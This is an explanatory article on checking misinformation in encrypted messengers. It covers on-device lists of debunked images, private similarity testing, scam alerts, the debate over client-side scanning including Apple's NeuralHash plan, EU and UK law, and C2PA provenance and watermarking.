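A tip to a fact-checker also exposes her words, but people are likely to use a built-in assistant more often and with less thought because it is one tap away from every message. Side Chat also draws on the surrounding conversation, which may include several people's remarks about their health or money. Sachdeva calls it "a more invasive feature that many will think twice before using."

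Meta can read only the WhatsApp messages that mention Meta AI or that someone shares with it, according to EFF and The Quint, an Indian news site. EFF was correcting a viral 2025 post, which falsely claimed that Meta's AI could read people's private conversations unless they switched on Advanced Chat Privacy, WhatsApp's setting for restricting AI features in a chat, and The Quint was correcting a similar claim. Critics object that any member of a chat can share messages from it with the assistant.

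The sister already had to trust her brother, as defenders of the assistant can point out, because he could always have read her message aloud to a neighbour or pasted it into a chatbot outside WhatsApp. But that doesn't mean the messenger should make passing her words to a company as easy as forwarding a message.

Advanced Chat Privacy gives her some control. When it is on, members can't use Side Chat in that conversation. WABetaInfo reports that Side Chat is also unavailable in chats with disappearing messages. But in a one-to-one chat her brother can turn Advanced Chat Privacy off again, and it can't stop him from giving a screenshot to another company's assistant.

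Private Processing goes further. If it works as Meta describes, the assistant can use a sender's message without anyone at Meta being able to read it. The same design keeps the sender from finding out that her message was used. When someone types "@Meta AI" in a group, everyone sees the question and can object. In Side Chat, only the person asking sees it, which spares the sender embarrassment but gives her no chance to object. Republic World's *Meta Launches Incognito Chat, Side Chat Coming Soon* lists fact-checking a claim among the things a user could do there without the other person knowing.

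Often the brother doesn't need to send her words. He can ask an assistant, "When do polling stations close tomorrow?", and nothing she wrote leaves his phone. This works for any claim he can put as a question of his own, but not for a photograph or a voice note, because then he wants to check the file itself.

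## Automatic checks on the phone against known falsehoods

An assistant helps only people who ask. Supporters of automatic checks want phones to compare each picture a user receives with a list of debunked ones and warn the user of any match, whether or not the user has doubts.

Automatic checks can also help protect privacy, since a phone that already holds the list can check a message without sending anything. The phone can warn the sister before she forwards the picture, so she can decide not to send it without a relative correcting her. One debunking can protect everyone whose phone has the list, while a tipline delivers it only to people who write in.

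### From the list to the warning

Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed such a system for WhatsApp. Suppose someone has printed "Polling stations close at noon tomorrow" across the photograph of the school gate, and fact-checkers debunked the picture during the previous election. The system would then work as follows.

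1. WhatsApp keeps a list of perceptual hashes of debunked pictures, including this one.
2. Every phone receives the list with the app and updates it from time to time.
3. The sister picks the picture and presses send. Before encrypting it, her phone computes its fingerprint and looks for a close match on the list. Recompression has changed 9 of the 256 digits, well below the 31 at which the Indian tipline study stopped counting two pictures as the same. The app warns her or refuses to send the picture.
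4. If the app only warns her and she sends it anyway, the app encrypts the picture as usual.
5. Her brother's phone decrypts the picture, computes the fingerprint again and checks its own copy of the list.
6. It finds the match and shows him a warning, which can include a link to the fact-check. It could also stop him from forwarding the picture.

If someone had cropped the picture so heavily that 60 digits changed, neither phone would show a warning.

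Each fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so a list covering 100,000 pictures would need only 3.2 megabytes. Reis and colleagues suggest shrinking it further with a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item is on a list. But an ordinary Bloom filter detects only exact matches, so it would miss the sister's copy, whose fingerprint is nine digits off.

Two optional parts of the proposal weaken the privacy argument. WhatsApp's owner, then called Facebook, could count matches and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send debunked pictures, so the phone would send the company information about its user. WhatsApp could also block pictures instead of labelling them, which takes the decision away from the user. Reis and colleagues leave that choice to WhatsApp, which does not seem to have adopted the proposal.

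### How much spreads after the debunking

A list of known fakes is useful only if people keep sharing them. To find out whether they do, Reis and colleagues collected images from public political WhatsApp groups around two national elections and looked for copies of pictures that fact-checkers had debunked.

| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August to November 2018 | February to June 2019 |
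| Public groups | 414 | 4,250 |
| All images shared | 34,109 | about 810,000 |
| Debunked images found | 135 | 205 |
| Shares of those images | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares that came after the first fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

The Indian figure falls to 71.7% without one picture that people shared 1,089 times after fact-checkers had debunked it.

That is still far higher than in the Indian tipline data from the same election, where only 38.9% of an image's shares in public groups came after the first tip. The difference is probably because Reis and colleagues counted only pictures that fact-checkers had debunked, some of which may have been circulating for years, while the tipline also received new ones. Automatic matching is therefore most useful against hoaxes that keep coming back.

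The percentages are an upper limit on what the system could prevent, because reaching them would require every phone to get the new entry at once and everyone to heed the warning. Reis and colleagues also used a perceptual hash to find the copies, so they missed any too heavily altered for it to recognise. The groups they studied were public and political, and may differ a lot from family chats.

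Debunked pictures made up 6.5% of the images shared in the Brazilian groups and under 0.4% in the Indian ones. Reis and colleagues expect that most users would rarely notice the system, because most never share viral misinformation. But the percentages are also low because fact-checkers review few pictures, and the system would not flag any of the others.

### Testing a picture without revealing it

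A readable list of known fakes on billions of phones is easy to extract, and someone spreading a fake could edit the fake until it no longer matched. If the list stays on a server instead, the phone has to send something to check against it. Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*, point out that sending a fingerprint of a picture is not much safer than sending the picture itself, because the server can compare it with the fingerprints of known pictures.

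Cryptographic protocols can hide the fingerprint, but the best one available to Hua and colleagues took about 27 seconds to check a picture against a million others and missed almost 17% of slightly altered copies. They made the check faster by revealing a little information about the fingerprint. The phone randomly picks some of the fingerprint's 256 digits, randomly flips a few of those, and sends them with their positions. The server returns every entry that roughly matches, and the phone makes the final comparison.

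In tests on social media images, the server returned 9.3% of the database on average, which included the similar pictures at least 95% of the time. When the server tried to detect whether a user had one particular picture, fewer than half of its positive guesses were right. A full check against 8.4 million pictures took less than half a second.

These privacy results mainly cover a single check, though, and people receive many pictures. Each check also downloads 9.3% of the list, or about 3 megabytes if the list has a million entries, so a phone that checked a dozen pictures would have downloaded more data than the whole list contains.

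*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes another approach, which puts the whole list on the phone in scrambled form. The server scrambles each entry with a secret number B. To look up an item, the phone has to scramble it the same way without learning B or showing the server the item.

Let h be a number computed from the item. The phone picks a random secret number A and sends h^A. The server raises this to the power B and sends it back. The phone then undoes A:

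((h^A)^B)^(1/A) = h^B

For example, suppose h = 4, A = 3 and B = 5, and each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The phone sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. The server computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. To undo A, the phone raises this result to the fourth power, because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps and A × 4 = 12 counts as 1. It gets 81, which leaves 12, the same remainder as 4⁵ = 1,024. This is the scrambled form of the phone's item, which the phone can now look for in the list. The server received only 18, which any other item could have produced with a different A. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back to A or B.

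A 2022 phone did its own calculations in less than 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the delay would come from the network. A list of a million entries would take up about 98 megabytes.

### How users could check the list

In the same design, the organisations that choose the entries, which could be fact-checkers, sign each one. When the phone finds a match, it can unlock the signature and see who listed the item. If the signature is missing or invalid, the phone ignores the match. A user who disputes a warning can publish the item with its signature as proof of who listed it, though this also reveals that the user had it.

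The server's operator also publishes a fingerprint of the whole list in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Each phone checks the list it received against the latest entry in the log and rejects it if they differ. The operator therefore could not secretly give one region a different list.

An auditor can use the log to check that everyone has the same list, but needs the original items to check that they are false. Opponents of client-side scanning fear that governments would have other material added to it. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy their system, and note that only a few kinds of content, such as phishing and child abuse material, currently have lists good enough for it.

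Their design also has a serious limitation for pictures. It uses cryptographic hashes, which change completely when a file changes at all, so it would miss the sister's recompressed copy. They rejected perceptual hashes because attackers can craft harmless pictures that match an entry, or slightly edit a listed picture to avoid a match. Scheffler and Mayer's survey *SoK* (2023) estimates that even the best perceptual hash would produce about 135 accidental matches a day among 4.5 billion harmless WhatsApp images. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) deals with public checks on systems that match child abuse images privately.

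### What a list cannot catch

A list of known falsehoods can't catch a hoax that someone invents the night before the election, and it can miss text messages that have been reworded. A phone could compare meanings instead of exact words, since embedding models can search by meaning in under 200 megabytes of memory, according to *As We May Search* (2026). But it would then have the same difficulty as the tiplines with true messages that closely resemble false ones.

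Genuine pictures with false captions are a bigger problem. Reis and colleagues cite research finding that old pictures and crude fakes are the most common visual misinformation, and they would put the old pictures on the list too. If the list included a real photograph of a 2015 flood that people had passed off as recent, the phone would flag it both when someone presented it as today's flood and when someone shared it on the anniversary. The warning "False" would be wrong in the second case, but "This photograph is from 2015" would be accurate in both.

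### What small language models add

A language model on the phone can assess a message that isn't on a list of known falsehoods. Google's Chrome browser and Apple's devices already include small models. *FakeZero* (2025) describes a misinformation detector for Facebook and X that runs entirely in the user's browser, using compact models that can respond in under 150 milliseconds.

Barcelos and Parraga (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tested 11 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used pairs of contrasting statements to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates true from false, then scored new claims by their position along it. On two of three benchmarks, this method did at least as well as asking the model directly. The smallest models, which are the easiest to run on a phone, gained the most.

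The method relies only on what the model learned in training. That may be enough to check a claim about an old miracle cure, but not one about tomorrow's polling hours. Looking those up online means sending a query from the phone.

Encryption could hide the query from the server. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (2026), the user's device encrypts a numerical representation of the text, and the server classifies it and searches for related material without decrypting it. According to *As We May Search*, this kind of computation is currently too slow for interactive searches.

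### Scam alerts in WhatsApp and Google Messages

No major messenger seems to check private messages for false claims automatically, but two check them for scams. WhatsApp began releasing Scam Alert on 8 December 2026 in countries where English is widely spoken, and plans to add more languages next year, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026). Google Messages has had Scam Detection since March 2025. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that the feature now covers more than 20 countries, and that the newest flagship phones in the United States, Canada and Britain use an on-device version of Google's Gemini model.

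Once a WhatsApp user turns on Scam Alert, the phone downloads a small model trained on scams that other users have reported. If the model flags a message, WhatsApp pauses the chat and displays "This may be a scam", with details such as where the sender is writing from and any groups the two share (Starks, 2026, *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*). The sender doesn't see the warning. The user can block and report the sender or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there.

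The table is based on an engineering post by Meta (2026), Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, and Google's help pages.

| | WhatsApp Scam Alert | Google Messages Scam Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On |
| Messages it checks | From people not in the user's contacts | From people not in the user's contacts |
| What the phone may send without a report | Counts of warnings and of users' responses, which WhatsApp sees only as approximate totals | Links in messages and, if the messages are unencrypted, possibly their contents |
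| What the user can choose to share | The last 5 messages received, after marking a chat as trusted; reports of scams | The last 10 incoming messages and the sender's number, when reporting spam |
| Published error rate | None | None |

Google's announcement says all message processing stays on the device, but the help page says the wider spam protection that includes Scam Detection uploads links to check whether they are malicious.

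Meta's safeguards resemble those that Thomas and colleagues proposed. Meta records every version of the model in a public log before any phone can download it, and the phone refuses a version that doesn't match the log. Users can keep a log of what the model flagged, and outside researchers can check whether the model looks for anything besides scams. Auditing a model is harder than auditing a list, because researchers can only test it with examples instead of checking every item.

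A check like this doesn't need the messenger's cooperation. Pixel phones look for scams in notifications from many popular chat apps, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. The feature is on by default, works only in English and runs on the phone.

Neither company has published how often its warnings are wrong. Meta plans to estimate false alarms from users' responses, but a victim who believes the scammer may mark the chat as trusted, which would make a correct warning look like a mistake. Those responses also can't reveal scams the model misses, because users see no warning. Google's figure of over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month includes everything its systems blocked or flagged, even by mistake.

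Google has also cited a survey of 5,100 people that it ran with the polling company YouGov. Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, report that Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to recall no scam texts in the previous week. The survey compares people with different phones in different circumstances, so it can't isolate the effect of Scam Detection, and it didn't measure false alarms.

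Scam alerts show that a phone can check messages as they arrive while the text stays on the device, but they are much weaker evidence that it could catch false claims. A stranger's approach and a request for money often reveal a scam, while a false closing time looks just like a true one. Both systems also skip messages from contacts, so they would have to start reading family chats to catch the sister's message.

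## The case against client-side scanning

The scam alerts in WhatsApp and Google Messages already inspect private messages on the phone, although only the phone's owner sees the warning. Critics of client-side scanning fear what such software could lead to. Fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, including the modern encryption pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, have made this case most fully.

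*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about scanners that look for evidence of crime, especially images of child sexual abuse. The phone reports any match with a list of known images to the company, usually to a human reviewer, and the company may then tell the police. Police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for such systems since 2018 as a way to get evidence without weakening encryption. Abelson and colleagues reply that encrypting a message achieves little if software has already searched it.

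### Four objections to a scanner on every phone

A company that scans on its own servers sees only what people upload, but a scanner on the phone could, with a small change, also search photographs that nobody has shared and notes that the owner wrote for herself. Abelson and colleagues call this bulk interception, spread across everyone's devices. They also point out that expense protects people from needless surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so police have to choose their targets, whereas a scanner on every phone would search everybody cheaply and without a warrant.

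Outsiders can't tell what the scanner is looking for. Possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries, so the people who maintain the scanner's list of image fingerprints can't publish the images themselves. A government could press them to add other material, or hack their computers to add it, and phone owners would see only more unreadable numbers.

A government could even fool honest list-keepers. To find everyone who has a certain photograph of a protest, it could alter an abuse image until its fingerprint matches the photograph's, then submit the image to the list. The list-keepers would see a real abuse image and add it, and every phone that holds the protest photograph would report a match.

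A scanner also gives attackers another way to target users. In 2009 China ordered computer makers to supply new PCs with Green Dam, a program it advertised as a pornography filter. Green Dam also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. It was so badly written that any website its users visited could take over their computers. Attackers can target the scanner's update system too. French and Dutch police once took over Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version. And if the scanner reports matches automatically, an attacker can send someone a harmless-looking picture designed to trigger a report.

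The last objection is that a scanner built for one purpose will be used for others. Abelson and colleagues write that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." The European Union was already discussing terrorism and organised crime as targets alongside child abuse. Europol, the EU's police agency, used a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, which would flag hunters and novelists if applied to ordinary phones. This objection is a political forecast that nobody can prove in advance, but dismissing it means trusting every future government not to change what the scanner looks for.

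Abelson and colleagues also doubt that scanning would catch many criminals. They cite a study in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of the test images from perceptual hashing. If only some messengers scanned, serious offenders could switch to one that didn't, and the scanner would mostly search people who had no reason to leave.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Apple proposed the first concrete design in August 2021. For iPhone owners who backed up their photos to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would have compared each photo with a list of known abuse images, using a new perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Cryptography would have kept the result hidden from the phone, and from Apple until an account had 30 matches. An Apple employee would then have reviewed low-resolution copies of the matching photos before anyone made a report.

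| Apple's safeguard | Objection from Abelson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The phone checks only photographs bound for iCloud | A small software change could extend the check to everything on the phone |
| The list includes an image only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions supply it | Allied governments could submit the same image, and Apple could drop the rule under pressure |
| Apple sees nothing until an account has 30 matches | Apple could lower the number |
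| A second, secret hash and a human reviewer catch mistakes | Governments could still press Apple to look for other pictures |
| An outside body can check the list | Apple had not said who this would be |

The threshold of 30 matches protected well against accidental matches. Scheffler and Mayer's estimate for the best perceptual hash is equivalent to 3 accidental matches per 100 million images. At that rate, someone with 20,000 photographs would have about a 0.06% chance of at least one accidental match. Among a billion such people, about 600,000 would have one, but almost nobody would have 30 unless the errors were clustered, as they might be in a long series of similar pictures.

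The threshold does less against deliberate attacks, and NeuralHash was easy to attack. A version of it was already in iOS 14, the iPhone's operating system at the time, and outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made pictures with the same fingerprint as a chosen, different picture and released a tool for making more. Researchers also found two pairs of unrelated photographs in ImageNet, a large research collection, that had the same fingerprint by chance.

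An attacker trying to frame someone would still have needed fingerprints from Apple's secret list, 30 matching pictures on the victim's phone, and a way past the second hash and the reviewer. Flooding the reviewers with false alarms would have been easier. The attacks therefore showed how quickly outsiders could reverse-engineer software that ships on the phone, but not that Apple would have reported innocent people to the police.

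Apple postponed the launch, a decision Abelson and colleagues praised, and abandoned the plan in December 2022. In an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple made much the same case as its critics, saying that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Apple kept another feature from the same announcement. Communication Safety looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive in iMessage and warns the child. The original version would also have alerted the parents of children under 13. Abelson and colleagues warned that these alerts could out gay children to their families, and Apple removed the automatic alerts before release. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether the feature would satisfy the scanning rules then being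 discussed in Europe. A reader thought it would not, because it protects children from nude pictures, while the European plan aims to catch adults who share abuse images.

### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups begin their argument with the victims, whose images can circulate for years after the abuse. End-to-end encryption stops a company from finding those images on its servers. Abelson and colleagues write that Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in a single year, but that nobody publishes proper figures on how many led to investigations or convictions.

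Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, complains that while EU governments spent three years failing to agree, child protection fell behind the growing scale of abuse online. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations when Europe's temporary scanning rules were about to lapse in 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of known abuse images, says matching against such lists is effective and preserves privacy. Matching known images does intrude less than software that interprets new pictures or conversations, because it reveals nothing about pictures that don't match.

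The best-known technical reply came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), they argued that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations, and that critics should judge particular designs instead of the whole idea. They thought involving several child-protection organisations around the world could keep any one government from controlling the list.

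That is a fair answer to the worry about secret additions, and better than relying on one body to keep the list. But it doesn't help much if a government openly requires the company by law to look for something else. The critics have the stronger argument about what governments might later demand, though the officials have the stronger one about what engineers can build.

### If the phone only shows a warning

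Abelson and colleagues say their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies, even if it only asks the phone's owner to reconsider. That claim seems too strong for a fact-checking system like the one Reis and colleagues proposed, if the system leaves out their options for blocking pictures and collecting statistics. If the phone tells only its owner about a match, police can't use the system to find everyone with a photograph of a protest, and nobody can use a doctored picture to get an enemy reported.

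Abelson and colleagues contrast scanners with antivirus software, which also searches a device but works for its user. A warning about debunked pictures resembles antivirus software if users choose to turn it on and can turn it off, but not if the messenger imposes the check or refuses to send a picture.

There is also little need to keep the list secret, because fact-checkers publish the pictures they debunk. Anyone could compare the list with the published verdicts. With the public log that Thomas and colleagues designed, a government could not secretly add a picture to the list for one country.

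Someone could still abuse a public list, because a false warning does harm even if nobody reports anything. If a ruling party pressed fact-checkers to list a genuine photograph of ballot-stuffing, every phone with the list would label the photograph fake. Critics can fairly say that a list of falsehoods is easier to misuse than a list of abuse images. Almost everyone agrees on what counts as an abuse image, but people constantly disagree about what is false, and governments are often party to the dispute.

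Someone could also use matching fingerprints to discredit a genuine news photograph. They would make a fake with the same fingerprint and spread it until fact-checkers debunked it, and phones would then flag the genuine photograph too. An auditor would see only the fake and its correct verdict. A link to the fact-check would limit the damage, because readers who opened it would see that the debunked picture was a different one.

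Evasion also becomes easier. Apple's design hid matches from the phone, but a fact-checking warning has to be visible to be useful. The maker of a fake could therefore keep editing it until the warning disappeared, then send out that version. Old copies, which many people forward innocently, would still trigger the warning.

A scanner that only warns still adds software that attackers could exploit. But comparing fingerprints takes little code, and the messenger already has to process pictures from strangers and install updates. The risk would be greater if the phone ran a language model to judge new claims.

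The main dispute is over whether a scanner that only warns users would stay limited to that. An update could make the phone report its matches to the company, and a public log of the list would not reveal that change. Outsiders would have to examine the app itself, which is hard with closed-source software such as WhatsApp.

A messenger's owner could already release an update that copies every message, so supporters can argue that the matcher gives it no new power. But the matcher would make it easier for a government to order surveillance and for the company to comply. A company without a scanner can tell a court that it would have to build one. Once a matcher runs on every phone, the government need only ask for a change in what the matcher does with its results. Abelson and colleagues note that the EU, Britain and Australia already have laws that can compel companies to redirect existing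 scanning tools.

Whether such a matcher is acceptable depends a lot on who controls it. The case for it is strongest when users install it themselves, the list is public, and independent researchers can inspect the software, and weakest when the messenger turns it on for everyone and only the company can see how it works.

### The law in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control". It would have allowed orders to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. National governments in the Council of the EU agreed their own position on 26 November 2025. That position leaves out compulsory detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. In a statement published by the Council, Hungary objected that this did too little for children. Opponents of the regulation feared that companies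 would feel pressed to scan "voluntarily". Trilogues, the talks between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission, began on 9 December 2025.

EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, but since 2021 a separate temporary law had made an exception for companies that voluntarily scanned their services for child sexual abuse. Negotiators failed to agree on an extension in March 2026, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

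The EU revived its interim rules on voluntary detection in July 2026. Parliament voted on 9 July to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, and the Council accepted the change. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the Council said this did not settle its position on the permanent law. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, dated 24 July, applies until 3 April 2028.

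The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) does not apply to messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". This wording appears to cover messages that the sender's phone has not yet encrypted and messages that the recipient's phone has already decrypted, so a company could not use this exception to scan encrypted chats on the phone.

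The exception also does not cover fact-checking, because its sole purpose is to combat child sexual abuse. A messaging company that checked European users' chats for debunked pictures would have to comply with the ordinary confidentiality rules, which would probably mean asking for consent. It is less clear whether those rules treat software as surveillance if it informs only the phone's owner.

The permanent regulation is still unsettled, and the sixth trilogue ended on 29 September 2026 without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Parliament wants to allow only pre-approved searches of particular suspects for known images. Many governments want companies to remain free to scan all users' unencrypted messages, and at least nine would include new images and grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win a child's trust for sexual abuse. A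 leaked German diplomatic cable describes these positions, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

The same article reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a newer leak puts that in doubt. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, has proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted chats from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a long-standing campaigner against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against them.

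Governments' ambassadors discussed the plans on 2 December, and the institutions set the next trilogue for 8 December, when they hoped to finish. If they fail, the temporary law, which excludes encrypted chats, still applies until April 2028.

### The law in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 supports the government side's case more strongly than the EU's temporary law does. Section 121 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content in private messages as well as public posts, and it makes no exception for encrypted services. Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report, and the technology must meet accuracy standards that ministers have approved.

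While Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill, Signal threatened to leave Britain, and WhatsApp said it would rather be blocked there than weaken its encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning technology only where it was technically feasible, but the power to require it stayed in the Act. Ofcom began consulting on accuracy standards for the technology in December 2024, and it can't order any service to scan until ministers have approved the standards.

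Britain can also issue secret orders under its surveillance laws. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering British users optional end-to-end encryption for most of their iCloud data, after press reports that the government had demanded access to it. This case involved stored files rather than scanning, but it supports critics' fear that a government could press a company to change its software without telling users.

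The Online Safety Act is some evidence against the fear that scanning powers always expand. Abelson and colleagues worried about a 2021 draft that also covered lawful speech that some people find upsetting. Ministers later dropped the duties on such material for adults, and Ofcom's power over private messages covers child sexual abuse but not false claims.

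## Checking where a message or image came from

Tiplines, assistants and warning lists all need someone to decide whether a claim is true. Supporters of origin checks would rather have the phone show where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it since, and let the reader judge the rest.

They argue that a machine can verify where something came from more reliably than whether it is true. To find out whether polling stations close at noon, a checker has to search for the official hours, pick a trustworthy source and read it correctly. A phone can compute whether a picture has changed since a particular camera signed it, using only the file and a few cryptographic keys. The result is the same in Telugu as in English, and the phone can check a picture that no fact-checker has ever seen. A ruling party could press fact-checkers to call a genuine photograph of ballot-stuffing false,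 but that would not invalidate the camera's signature.

Checking an image's origin can also help show that it is real. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that he and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights group, began building tools for verifiable photographs about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

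### How a phone signs and verifies a photograph

The main standard for recording a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach them to every picture from the built-in camera app.

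If the sister takes the photograph of the school gate with such a phone, the process under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification is as follows.

1. The camera app writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, such as which device took it.
2. The app computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the assertions, which ties the record to this one file.
3. The app lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the app embeds in the picture file.
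4. If she edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest, with a new hash and a list of the changes, and keeps the first.
5. Her brother's phone checks the latest signature with the signer's public key. It also checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list that C2PA manages.
6. His phone computes the hash of the picture it received. If the result matches the signed one, the phone can show him the record.

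The signer is usually the maker of the camera or program, not the photographer. Google (2025) says nobody, including Google, can use a Pixel's credentials to link pictures to their owner or to each other. Because certificates expire, the record also needs a trusted timestamp as evidence that the camera signed the picture while the certificate was valid. Timestamps usually come from an outside server, but a Pixel 10 can create its own when offline.

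A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the key holder signed it, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the record could already have been false when it was signed.

### Attacks on the signatures

The cryptography in C2PA is well tested, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found serious faults in how the standard uses it. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so they could replace the timestamp on a picture without any validator detecting the change. They were also able to change the location recorded in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, because the phone leaves that part of the file unsigned so that users can remove it later.

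Stolen or misused keys are a bigger problem. Photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid.

The C2PA standard makes checks for revoked certificates optional, partly for privacy. If a phone asked the issuer about a certificate each time its user opened a picture, the issuer could learn something about what the user was viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that phones download whole lists of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the specification forbids this. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions.

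Apple tried to close some of these gaps with Reference Image, which it introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September (Apple, 2026). As Gregory explains, each camera sensor creates its own key in the factory and signs the raw picture before any software can touch it. The phone also records the earliest and latest times it could have taken the picture. If the owner later wants a proof, Apple's sealed servers check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign that image. All Reference Images share this second signature, so it doesn't identify the photographer. If a sensor's pictures start to look physically implausible, Apple can revoke all the pictures from that sensor.

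Owners have to switch the mode on before taking the picture. At launch they could not use it in China or take Reference Images in the EU. Another objection, from developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), is that someone could photograph a fake on a screen and the sensor would sign the result as a genuine photograph. Gregory notes that Apple has not said whether its fraud checks cover this.

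### Watermarks in AI-generated pictures

A watermark is part of the picture itself, unlike a signature, which is stored beside the picture in the file, and it can survive recompression. In a simple version, a program raises or lowers the brightness of each of a million pixels by 2 levels out of 255, too little for a viewer to notice, following a secret pattern. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the pixels that the program would have raised, subtracts the others and divides by a million. An unmarked picture gives a result near 0, usually within about 0.05 if brightness typically varies by 50 levels, and a marked picture gives about 2. Even if recompression removed three quarters of the change, the result would be 0.5, ten times the usual noise.

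Google's SynthID, the best-known watermarking system, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. OpenAI also puts SynthID marks in images from ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo, and Apple plans to add them to most pictures that people edit with its AI tools. A watermark like this mainly identifies AI-generated material. The lack of one doesn't show that a picture came from a camera, because many image generators add no watermark.

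Checking an image can also reduce the user's privacy. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* directs people to the Gemini app, so a brother checking his sister's picture would have to give it to Google. According to the page, the app's SynthID check detects only content from Google's own models. Gemini also adds "its own reasoning" to the result, so the answer mixes a fairly dependable test with a chatbot's judgment.

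Skilled attackers can remove watermarks. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that do this almost perfectly with little loss of quality. It also warns about "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic. Someone who wanted to discredit the ballot-stuffing photograph could make a trivial edit with an AI tool, and the copy might then carry an AI mark. Real pictures can also be mislabelled by mistake, as when Meta put its "Made with AI" label on real photographs, according to PhoneArena.

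### What WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and iMessage do to the data

Credentials help the brother only if they reach his phone. Messengers usually recompress photos to save data, and many remove metadata, which can include the photo's location. Recompression alone would make the C2PA check fail, because the photo would no longer match the signed hash even if the manifest survived.

| Messenger | Photo sent the ordinary way | Photo sent as a file |
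|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Removes metadata | Delivers the original |
| Telegram | Removes metadata | Delivers the original |
| Signal | Removes metadata | Accounts conflict |
| iMessage | Delivers the original | Delivers the original |

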